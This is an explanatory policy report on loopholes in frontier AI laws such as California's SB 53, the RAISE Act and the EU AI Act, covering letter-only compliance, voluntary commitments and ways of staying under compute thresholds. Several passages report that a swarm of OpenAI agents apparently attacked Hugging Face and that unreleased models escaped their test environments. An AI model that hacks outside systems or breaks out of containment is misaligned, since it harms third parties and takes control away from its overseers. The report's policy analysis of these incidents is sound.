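# Loopholes in frontier AI law: why compliance is uneven and how to draft for the least cooperative developer

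## What counts as a loophole, and which AI laws are at issue

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one since 2025, and the European Union's AI Act covers the same kind of model. Legislators in all four places want to lower the chance of a catastrophe, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a cyberattack that no human directs. They usually require developers to write down how they handle such risks, publish much of it, and report when something goes wrong. Much of what a developer must do therefore depends on wording that developers interpret for themselves and, in places, write themselves.

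Alder and Birch are two imaginary developers, both large enough to fall fully under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Each must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Each trains an existing model for four more months, finds that it has become noticeably better at breaking into computer systems, and releases it. Alder treats the model as substantially modified, so it repeats its risk tests, publishes the findings and releases the model three weeks late. Birch has a published policy that only a model trained from scratch triggers the requirement, so it releases its model on time with a page of release notes.

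Birch can defend its reading from the statute's text. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the Act, does not define "substantially modified". It requires a large developer to describe how the developer itself decides when a modification is big enough to call for disclosure. A court might still reject Birch's reading, because the Act also directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and a policy under which no modification ever counts would leave the phrase with almost no effect. Until a court does so, Birch keeps its three-week lead and has lower costs than Alder.

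### Letter, purpose and loophole

The letter of a law is what its words require. Its purpose, or "spirit", is the result its makers intended. A loophole is a gap between the two that lets a developer act lawfully, or arguably so, while defeating the purpose. If a city orders landlords to install smoke alarms but forgets to mention batteries, a landlord who installs an empty alarm has met the letter of the law but not its purpose. Letter-only compliance means doing only what the words require when the purpose would require more. Birch's release notes are an example.

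The words "arguably so" matter in that definition because few gaps in these laws are clear enough for a lawyer to promise a client victory in court. A developer needs only an argument good enough that the Attorney General, the sole official who can sue for penalties under SB 53, would expect a long case and a doubtful result.

A law's purpose is much harder to establish than its letter, so the word "loophole" is easy to abuse. Anyone who wants a stricter law can call its limits loopholes. Calling something a loophole therefore requires some evidence of what lawmakers intended, and SB 53 supplies more than most statutes because it opens with a list of findings. One finding is that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, so "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" had become necessary. Another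 is that the state should track the most advanced systems while avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. Birch's conduct defeats the aim of consistent reporting, so the objection to it rests on more than critics' dislike. A complaint that SB 53 is too easy on start-ups has no such support in the text, because avoiding burdens on smaller companies is part of the law's purpose.

### What a loophole is not

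If Birch had released an entirely new frontier model and published nothing, that would have been an open violation of SB 53 under any reading, and the remedy would have been enforcement. In this field, though, a large developer can also break the law by breaking a promise that the law never required it to make, because SB 53 exposes it to penalties for departing from its own safety framework. Whether it has done so depends on the wording of a company document, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

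A deliberate exclusion is a case that lawmakers chose to leave out. For example, a company that has trained a model above California's size threshold but earns $300 million a year need not write a safety framework, because that duty applies only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. Whether or not the revenue threshold is a good one, a company below it isn't exploiting a loophole by not writing a framework. New York legislators likewise exempted accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

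Exclusions can become loopholes when a developer restructures to qualify for them. For example, a company with $600 million in revenue could move $200 million of it into a sister firm solely to fall below the revenue threshold for an exemption meant for small companies. SB 53 blocks this particular manoeuvre by counting affiliates' revenue with the developer's.

Honest ambiguity is more common than either. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but the Act doesn't define "extensively". Fifty engineers using a model for a week might qualify, or it might take daily use across the company, and two careful compliance officers could disagree in good faith. Guidance from a regulator would easily settle the matter.

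Ambiguities and loopholes look much the same from outside, because a confused developer and a cynical one can rely on the same phrase. Two rough tests are whether the developer would explain its reading to the regulator before acting on it, and whether it would keep that reading when it became inconvenient. Birch's policy probably fails the first test. California law makes some allowance for honest error. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but its duties to publish have no such exemption.

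The remaining category is a risk that no lawmaker foresaw, and the closest example so far doesn't fit it well. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found that a swarm of its own AI agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 didn't cover the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake.

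The definitions allow such an event to go unreported. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which mostly means one that kills or injures someone or that realises a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer need not report an intrusion that hurts nobody and causes less damage than that, unless the model also deceived the developer to get around controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

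The findings in SB 53 name both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, so legislators had the general danger in view. They also chose the threshold. Soon after the signing, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that it was significantly higher than in earlier drafts and warned that less information sharing might hamper governments in dealing with future harms. The gap therefore looks mostly like a deliberate exclusion that its author now regrets, though some of it may be accidental. The whistleblower part of the same Act has a second definition of "critical safety incident", which covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) even if it damages only property, and the Act doesn't explain the difference. Legislators seem to have foreseen AI hacking but not a serious case that caused only modest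 financial damage.

### The four laws

All of these laws rely on two technical ideas. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is a proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes compute thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. How to count the operations is also contested.

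A safety framework describes how a developer will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. It covers which dangerous capabilities the developer looks for, what findings would call for stronger safeguards, and who inside the company decides. The leading developers wrote frameworks before any law required them. The three states now require large developers to publish one and follow it.

The state laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a single regulatory template, with Illinois closely tracking the definitions and thresholds of the other two. In the table below, a "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois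 entries follow a National Law Review summary of the signed Act, and the EU entries follow the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Law | Who is covered | What starts the duties | What the developer must produce | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on large developers | Training such a model, or starting to; releasing a new or substantially modified one; discovering a critical safety incident (15 days to report) | Safety framework; transparency report at each release; summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Attorney General, in court; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
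| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 (in force January 2027) | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | As in California, with 72 hours to report an incident; large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a model in the state | As in California, with a framework that goes into detail; disclosure statement | Attorney General, in court; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports, makes rules and polices the disclosure statements |
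| Illinois, SB 315 (signed July 2026; in force January 2027) | The same developers | Disclosure statement from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028; 72 hours to report an incident | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | Attorney General, in court; the state emergency management agency receives reports and polices the disclosure statements |
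| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (duties since August 2025) | Providers of models presumed to carry systemic risk because training took more than 10^25 operations, or that the European Commission designates; no revenue test | Crossing the threshold (notice to the Commission within two weeks); placing the model on the EU market | Technical documentation; model evaluations, including adversarial tests; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office |

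Older accounts of the RAISE Act describe the law before it was amended. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written while the New York bill awaited the governor's decision, lists a ban on deploying any model that poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and a scope that depended on how much a developer had spent on compute. The amendment repealed that article, including the ban, and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 nearly clause by clause. Like California's law, the RAISE Act now mainly requires developers to write, publish and report, and then to do what they have written.

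The EU rules differ from the state laws in ways that matter for loopholes. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or reach warrant it, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The state laws allow neither, because they define a frontier model by the number of operations alone. The Commission can also demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself. Providers that want a simpler way to show compliance can follow a code of practice, which the AI Office arranged with outside experts and which adds detail that the Act leaves out.

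For now, evidence on how developers behave under such duties can come only from California and the EU, because New York's duties begin in January 2027 and Illinois will not require a framework or an audit until a year later. California's definitions could also change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model". The Legislature would have to adopt any changes. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly.

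### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 leaves so much to developers on purpose. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training, as well as yearly independent audits. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani and colleagues delivered it in June 2025 and summed up their approach as "trust but verify". The following month, Wiener announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he had rebuilt SB 53 on that approach.

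*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, sets out roughly how developers and the state divide the work. Developers hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check what the developers claim. The report adds that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad methods, while waiting may leave the public exposed. A law that makes developers produce evidence is meant to ease that choice. Bommasani and colleagues also noted the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, without which a legislature writing specific tests into statute in 2025 would have been guessing which tests were right.

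This is a respectable case for trust, but it depends on the checking being real, and one half of the design fared better than the other in Sacramento.

SB 53 relies heavily on trust in developers. It lists ten topics for a framework and requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the law specifies no standards or methods for a company to use, though the company must follow whatever it writes down. One topic, for example, is the use of outside parties to assess catastrophic risk. A developer that uses none could say so in a sentence and argue that it had described its approach.

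Legislators removed several verification provisions before the bill passed, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions. One version required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", but the final text has the looser wording about approaches. Another version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, and legislators dropped that requirement too. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill "very light-touch".

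Some checks survived in SB 53. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Employees who work on these risks are protected if they report a danger or a violation, and the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use. But the law gives that office no power to inspect a developer's records or test a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement will rest on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The paper comes from an advocacy group and gives too little credit to the reports the state receives, but the statute supports its main point that nobody outside the company routinely compares what a developer says with what it does.

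Defenders of the law could answer that it was meant to produce evidence for later legislation, and that binding constraints can wait until then. Singer and Phillips-Robins praise it in roughly those terms, as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". The answer has force, but it makes letter-only compliance a more serious problem, because the state learns nothing from a framework so vague that its author could never be caught breaking it. And since a large developer is liable for departing from its own framework, one that writes precise commitments takes on legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids. According to Ziosi, a year after the law passed, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, among other choices.

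New York and Illinois have since restored some of what California took out. In California, a large developer must send its summaries of internal risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. In New York, the developer may request another schedule, but the new office has to agree to it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the May version of the bill, also requires that another schedule be "agreed upon by the Agency". Both states cut the time for reporting an incident from California's 15 days to 72 hours, the window that SB 1047 had proposed. New York's office can adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. Illinois will require the yearly audit that California's legislators struck out, starting two years earlier than they had planned.

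## Why the same law binds developers unequally

Alder and Birch read the same phrase in the same statute, and only Birch took advantage of it. Birch needn't be run by worse people for that to happen. Letter-only compliance saves a developer money and time. Against that saving it can set a penalty if a court rejects its reading, and the customers, staff and trust it may lose whether or not a case ever reaches court. Letter-only compliance pays when

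S > p × F + R

where S is the saving, p is the chance that someone finds the gap and a court holds the conduct unlawful, F is the penalty, and R is the expected loss of customers, staff and trust. R allows for the chance that nobody outside notices, so a developer that works out of sight has a small R, however bad its conduct would look in a newspaper.

Legislators set F and can influence p. They have much less control over R, which depends on who buys from a developer, who works for it and how closely outsiders watch it.

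### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, Alder and Birch would each gain $20 million by skipping the risk tests and releasing three weeks early. Each would have a 10% chance of losing in court and paying $10 million, so the expected penalty is $1 million. They differ only in R, the amount each expects to lose through damage to its reputation if it skips the tests. Alder expects to lose $40 million, because it sells to hospitals and banks whose security teams read its reports, and many of its researchers joined because of its reputation for care. Birch expects to lose only $5 million, because it sells a cheap app to consumers who don't read transparency reports. Only Alder therefore runs the tests.

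Better detection alone would not persuade Birch to run the tests. Even if Birch were certain to lose in court, it would pay the $10 million penalty, lose another $5 million in trade, and still come out $5 million ahead by skipping them. At the original odds, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million before Birch ran the tests, while Alder would run them with no penalty.

Birch's early release then gives Alder more reason to skip the tests. Suppose customers worth $25 million to Alder would move to Birch during the three weeks, and Alder could keep them by releasing on the same day as Birch. Skipping the tests is now worth $45 million to Alder, more than the $41 million it would cost.

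| $ million, invented | Birch | Alder at first | Alder once Birch releases early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving (S) | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Expected penalty (p × F) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Customers, staff and trust (R) | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Net gain from letter-only compliance | +14 | −21 | +4 |

Alder's R will probably shrink too, because its hospital and bank customers will have no more careful developer to switch to once every developer publishes only a page of release notes. When both companies have dropped the tests, Birch no longer has a lead and the public has neither company's findings.

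Alder would have preferred to keep testing and stopped only because Birch did. A rule that made Birch run the tests would therefore keep Alder running them too, without any threat to Alder. This is the main reason to draft a law for the least cooperative developer, even if most developers are cooperative.

The savings from weaker safeguards can be large. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI tightened security for training and testing its models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and said that this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Governments may also feel pressure to follow a rival. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that policymakers have dismantled safety oversight for fear that another power will dominate AI. He writes about states, however,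 so his article is at most an analogy for what companies do.

### Careful and careless developers

The example covers a single duty, on which Alder starts out careful and Birch careless. The evidence doesn't support such a clear division among real developers.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI looks like an easy test, because companies either signed it or didn't. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. Euronews (2025) reported in August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had signed only the safety and security chapter and,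 according to TechInformed, had criticised the rest of the code for "overreach". Meta had signed nothing, having said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers, were also missing from the list.

Whether a company signs the code is weaker evidence of its good or bad faith than it looks. The code is voluntary, and the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. In the comparison above, signing lowers both p and F, which would appeal to Birch as much as to Alder. A company that refuses gives up those benefits but keeps more room to argue about what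 the Act's general wording requires of it.

The Commission has questioned companies that did not sign the code. Its power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Later that month it asked companies about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 of them, some Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That is more companies than have signed the code, so at least some of them must be non-signatories. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and a request for information is not a finding of wrongdoing.

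By August 2026, however, Meta had accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, as De Biase (2026) reports in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*.

### Promises made and kept

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that 16 companies kept the eight commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, guarding model weights against theft, and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording, and searched for company documents published by the end of 2024 that showed a company had met them. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and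 indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safe AI development, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

These figures measure disclosure better than conduct. The companies had not promised to publish anything except under the commitment on public reporting, so a company that had excellent security but published nothing about it would score zero. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, a subject on which companies have some reason for secrecy. Even so, at least one company satisfied each indicator for that commitment, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

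Companies that ranked higher overall also did not always do better on individual indicators. OpenAI ranked first, but only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough authority or resources, and Inflection scored just 37% overall. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

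Some companies met the wording of a promise without doing much for its purpose. Fourteen received full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got credit on child protection for working with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues scored generously because the commitments were so vague.

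A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), also covers Chinese and European developers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July. Experts graded nine companies in six areas, and none did better than C+. The grades cover governance and transparency as well as technical risk assessment, so they do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

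| Developer | EU code, September 2026 | White House commitments, score to end of 2024 | Safety index, July 2026 | Best grade | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 80% | C+ | B+, information sharing | D+, existential safety |
| OpenAI | Signed | 83% | C | B−, information sharing | D+, existential safety |
| Google | Signed | 77% | C | B−, information sharing | D, existential safety |
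| Meta | Refused | 67% | D+ | C−, safety frameworks | F, existential safety |
| Z.ai | Not signed | Not a party | D− | C−, current harms | F in three areas |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Not a party | D− | C−, current harms | F in two areas |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Not a party | F | D, safety frameworks and information sharing | F in three areas |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not a party | F | D−, current harms and information sharing | F in four areas |
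| Mistral | Signed | Not a party | F | D−, information sharing | F in five areas |

Mistral signed the whole EU code but has the lowest score of the nine, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. Meta gets a D− for current harms, below Z.ai and Alibaba, but both of those companies fail on risk assessment, where Meta gets a D+. Rankings also change quickly. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Meta had risen from sixth to fourth since the previous edition and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, and the index's reviewers said that all of the top four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development.

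OpenAI's record under SB 53 is just as hard to classify. The company lobbied against the bill in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. By then it had publicly acknowledged its agents' attack on Hugging Face and reported it to the EU's AI Office, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes, although SB 53 required no report. Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so silence would have been risky. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a day before that acknowledgement, OpenAI had disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment. Critics also accuse the company of departing from its own safety framework in February.

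Its request for a stricter law may have had mixed motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could form a "moat" against smaller rivals, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. In the invented example, Alder would have been acting in both its own interest and the public's by lobbying for a rule that bound Birch.

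How much a developer saves or risks by avoiding a duty depends on the duty. Publishing a model's capabilities costs little and attracts customers, whereas a programme against insider threats costs money and few buyers hear of it. For each duty, it is therefore more useful to ask which developer would gain most from a gap than to list irresponsible companies.

### Can a weak law be worse than none?

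If gaps can pull careful developers down, a weak law might leave AI less safe than no law would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) proves that this can happen in a mathematical model. The model has two companies that, unlike the rivals Alder and Birch, work on the same product. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a field such as healthcare and takes it to market. Each can make the product safer, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

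In the simplest version, only safety matters. The finished product earns revenue equal to its level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, a company that adds x earns 0.5x from it and pays x², so its best choice is 0.25. With no regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the product's safety level is 0.5.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below what the market was already delivering. The generalist knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it adds nothing. The specialist provides the full 0.49 itself and barely breaks even. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than it would be without the rule.

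Binding both companies has the opposite effect. Suppose the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1. Each company adds 0.5, safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not have achieved this by agreement, because once the generalist had added its 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding less. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device and suggest that it may explain why some firms ask to be regulated.

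In the full version, the companies invest in both performance and safety, and costs are still quadratic. Backfiring is common. Whenever both companies would invest in both without regulation, there is some safety minimum that would make the product less safe if it applied only to the specialist.

The model's assumptions limit how far its results apply to real laws. In the model, safety is a single number that the regulator can measure, everyone knows everyone's costs, and companies either meet the minimum or abandon the product. There is only one generalist, so no developer loses customers to a less careful rival, and Laufer and colleagues leave that kind of competition to later work. The theorems are also not based on data about actual firms.

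The result can't show that SB 53 or the EU's rules make AI less safe, because frontier AI laws place their duties on the generalist, and in the model a minimum for the generalist alone never backfires. The finding is a stronger objection to proposals to regulate only the uses of AI. In the model, a rule backfires only if it is weak, meaning that it requires no more than companies would have done anyway. That definition of weakness also applies to frontier law. California's duty to publish a safety framework comes close to meeting it for the leading developers, which already had frameworks.

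Weak laws could also do harm by using up public support for strong ones. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, weighs this against the possibility that a weak law makes a stronger one easier to pass, and finds the evidence unclear. It also points out that supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act did not take support away from a stronger bill, because neither was competing with one.

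### What keeps developers above the letter

R may be large for most developers on most duties. If so, developers will usually honour a law's purpose even where its wording is poor, and loopholes will matter only in a few cases.

Published norms are one source of that pressure. The Frontier Model Forum issues technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, and its members' high scores on the White House commitments are consistent with companies holding each other to a standard. But the members are also large and closely watched, and might have scored well without peer pressure. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has set out how its safety and transparency work matches the EU code. When a developer publishes such an account, journalists and customers can check its conduct against it.

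Customers and insurers may also put pressure on developers. Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules* advises that reputational damage often matters more than fines, and that the voluntary code on labelling AI content may become a benchmark for what customers expect. A hospital could make such a code binding by writing it into its contract with a developer. An insurer could charge more to a developer that won't show its test results. Both are plausible, but there is little evidence so far that procurement or insurance has changed how a frontier developer tests its models.

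The Trump administration's AI accord will test how well reputation works when companies have almost no other incentive to comply. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement under which companies police themselves, so p × F is close to zero. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. SB 53 requires no outside audit, so on this point the companies have promised more than they have to do under California law. The White House commitments of 2023 are a reason to wait and see how many of the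 companies keep their promises.

Concern for reputation affects only conduct that outsiders can see. When KQED looked into the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of containment. The other developers may have had nothing to disclose, or may have kept quiet. Reporting such a failure brings bad headlines that hiding it would avoid, so the more candid developer can end up with the worse reputation.

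Lawmakers can't set R directly, but they can make more of a developer's conduct visible to its customers and staff. Where compliance with a duty has to stay out of public view, as with much of the security around model weights, they should assume that R is close to zero for the least cooperative developer.

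## Thresholds set by training compute

A developer escapes almost all of these duties if its model falls outside the law's definitions. That mostly means using less than 10^26 operations of training compute under the three states' laws, or less than the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Outsiders can rarely see how much compute a developer used, so staying just under the threshold poses little risk to its reputation.

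### Why lawmakers count operations

Language models improve fairly predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Training compute combines size and data in one figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a common approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is compute in operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that it trains on. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 13 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. A developer can also work from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations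 a second, and that achieve 40% of that on average, a developer would need about 116 days to reach 8 × 10^25.

A training run that uses 20,000 chips for four months has to be planned, so a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate compute before the main training run and, if the estimate passes the threshold, to notify it then rather than wait for training to finish. The Commission also uses a lower compute figure, 10^23, to help decide which models are general-purpose, and explains this choice by calling compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but the most suitable approach at present.

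The American threshold of 10^26 operations predates the state laws that use it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it in October 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the federal government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) counted about 20 models that appeared to exceed 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and no known model above 10^26. The developer of a model between the two thresholds has duties under the EU's AI law but not under California's.

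### Four routes under the line

Pistillo and Villalobos analyse four techniques that raise a model's capability by more than the operation count would suggest. A developer can train an existing model further, train a new model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), enlarge an existing model, or spend more compute each time someone uses the model. The executive order, their American example, didn't explain how to treat any of the four. Current laws deal with some of them.

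Suppose Alder trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how well each attempt scores. Birch later distils Alder's finished model, using 2 × 10^25 operations. The table also covers two variations, one where an unrelated company, Cedar, does the reinforcement learning instead of Alder, and one where Birch uses fewer operations for distillation.

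| Model | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's, after 8 × 10^25 | Below the line, unless Alder already intends the further training | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| Alder's, after 3 × 10^25 more | Frontier model | Same model, same duties |
| Alder's, if Cedar adds the 3 × 10^25 | Frontier model, but perhaps without a frontier developer | Cedar becomes a provider with its own duties |
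| Birch's, distilled for 2 × 10^25 | Below the line | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| Birch's, distilled for 8 × 10^24 | Below the line | Below the line, unless the Commission designates it |

Illinois closely tracks the other two states' definitions, so its results are probably the same.

### Training an existing model further

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would probably not have covered Alder. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as counting later training only if the model had passed 10^26 operations before that training began. On that reading, a developer could have stopped training below the threshold and then fine-tuned the model as much as it liked without being covered.

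*California SB 53* (2025) closes that route by counting compute from the original training run together with compute from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The New York State Senate used the same words, so Alder's total in both states is 1.1 × 10^26. Alder may be covered from the start, because the definition of a frontier developer includes one that "intends to use" enough compute. But a developer that wanted to delay its duties could keep the decision about further training out of its written plans until the first run had finished.

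SB 53 is less clear about which operations count as reinforcement learning. Much of the compute can go into generating the model's attempts, and the rest into adjusting its parameters. Suppose Alder spent 2.4 × 10^25 operations on attempts and 0.6 × 10^25 on adjustments. If it counted only the adjustments, its total would be 8.6 × 10^25, and it would claim to be below the threshold. That reading strains the Act's wording, since reinforcement learning requires the model to make attempts, but the Act has no counting rules that exclude it.

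The European Commission's guidelines on counting training compute are stricter. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data, even if they discard most of that data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should count the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

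Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They worried that a plain cumulative total would include routine fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of a model's original compute and is extremely common. Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

The 15% figure is based on a scaling law in which a model's error falls in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is compute, and on a judgment that 2% is the smallest fall in error that researchers could reliably distinguish from chance. Achieving that fall requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144. This is an increase of 14.4%, which was rounded up to 15%.

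The calculation identifies the smallest detectable improvement, which may not be the smallest dangerous one. It also assumes that a developer adds more general training, but targeted training can achieve more with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A 15% allowance would also create a gap in SB 53, because a developer with a model at 9 × 10^25 operations could add 14% more and pass 10^26 without counting the addition. The trigger makes more sense for companies that modify someone else's model.

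SB 53 is weakest where two companies share the training. If Alder publishes its model after the first stage and Cedar adds the reinforcement learning, the finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold, and neither company does so alone. Cedar could argue that the finished model is a frontier model without a frontier developer. The Attorney General could answer that the count includes the original run, whoever carried it out.

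New York's law gives prosecutors a slightly stronger basis for a case because it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". That would probably cover two companies that had planned the split, but it would not obviously cover a company that picked up a published model on its own initiative. SB 53's list of definitions does not include "person".

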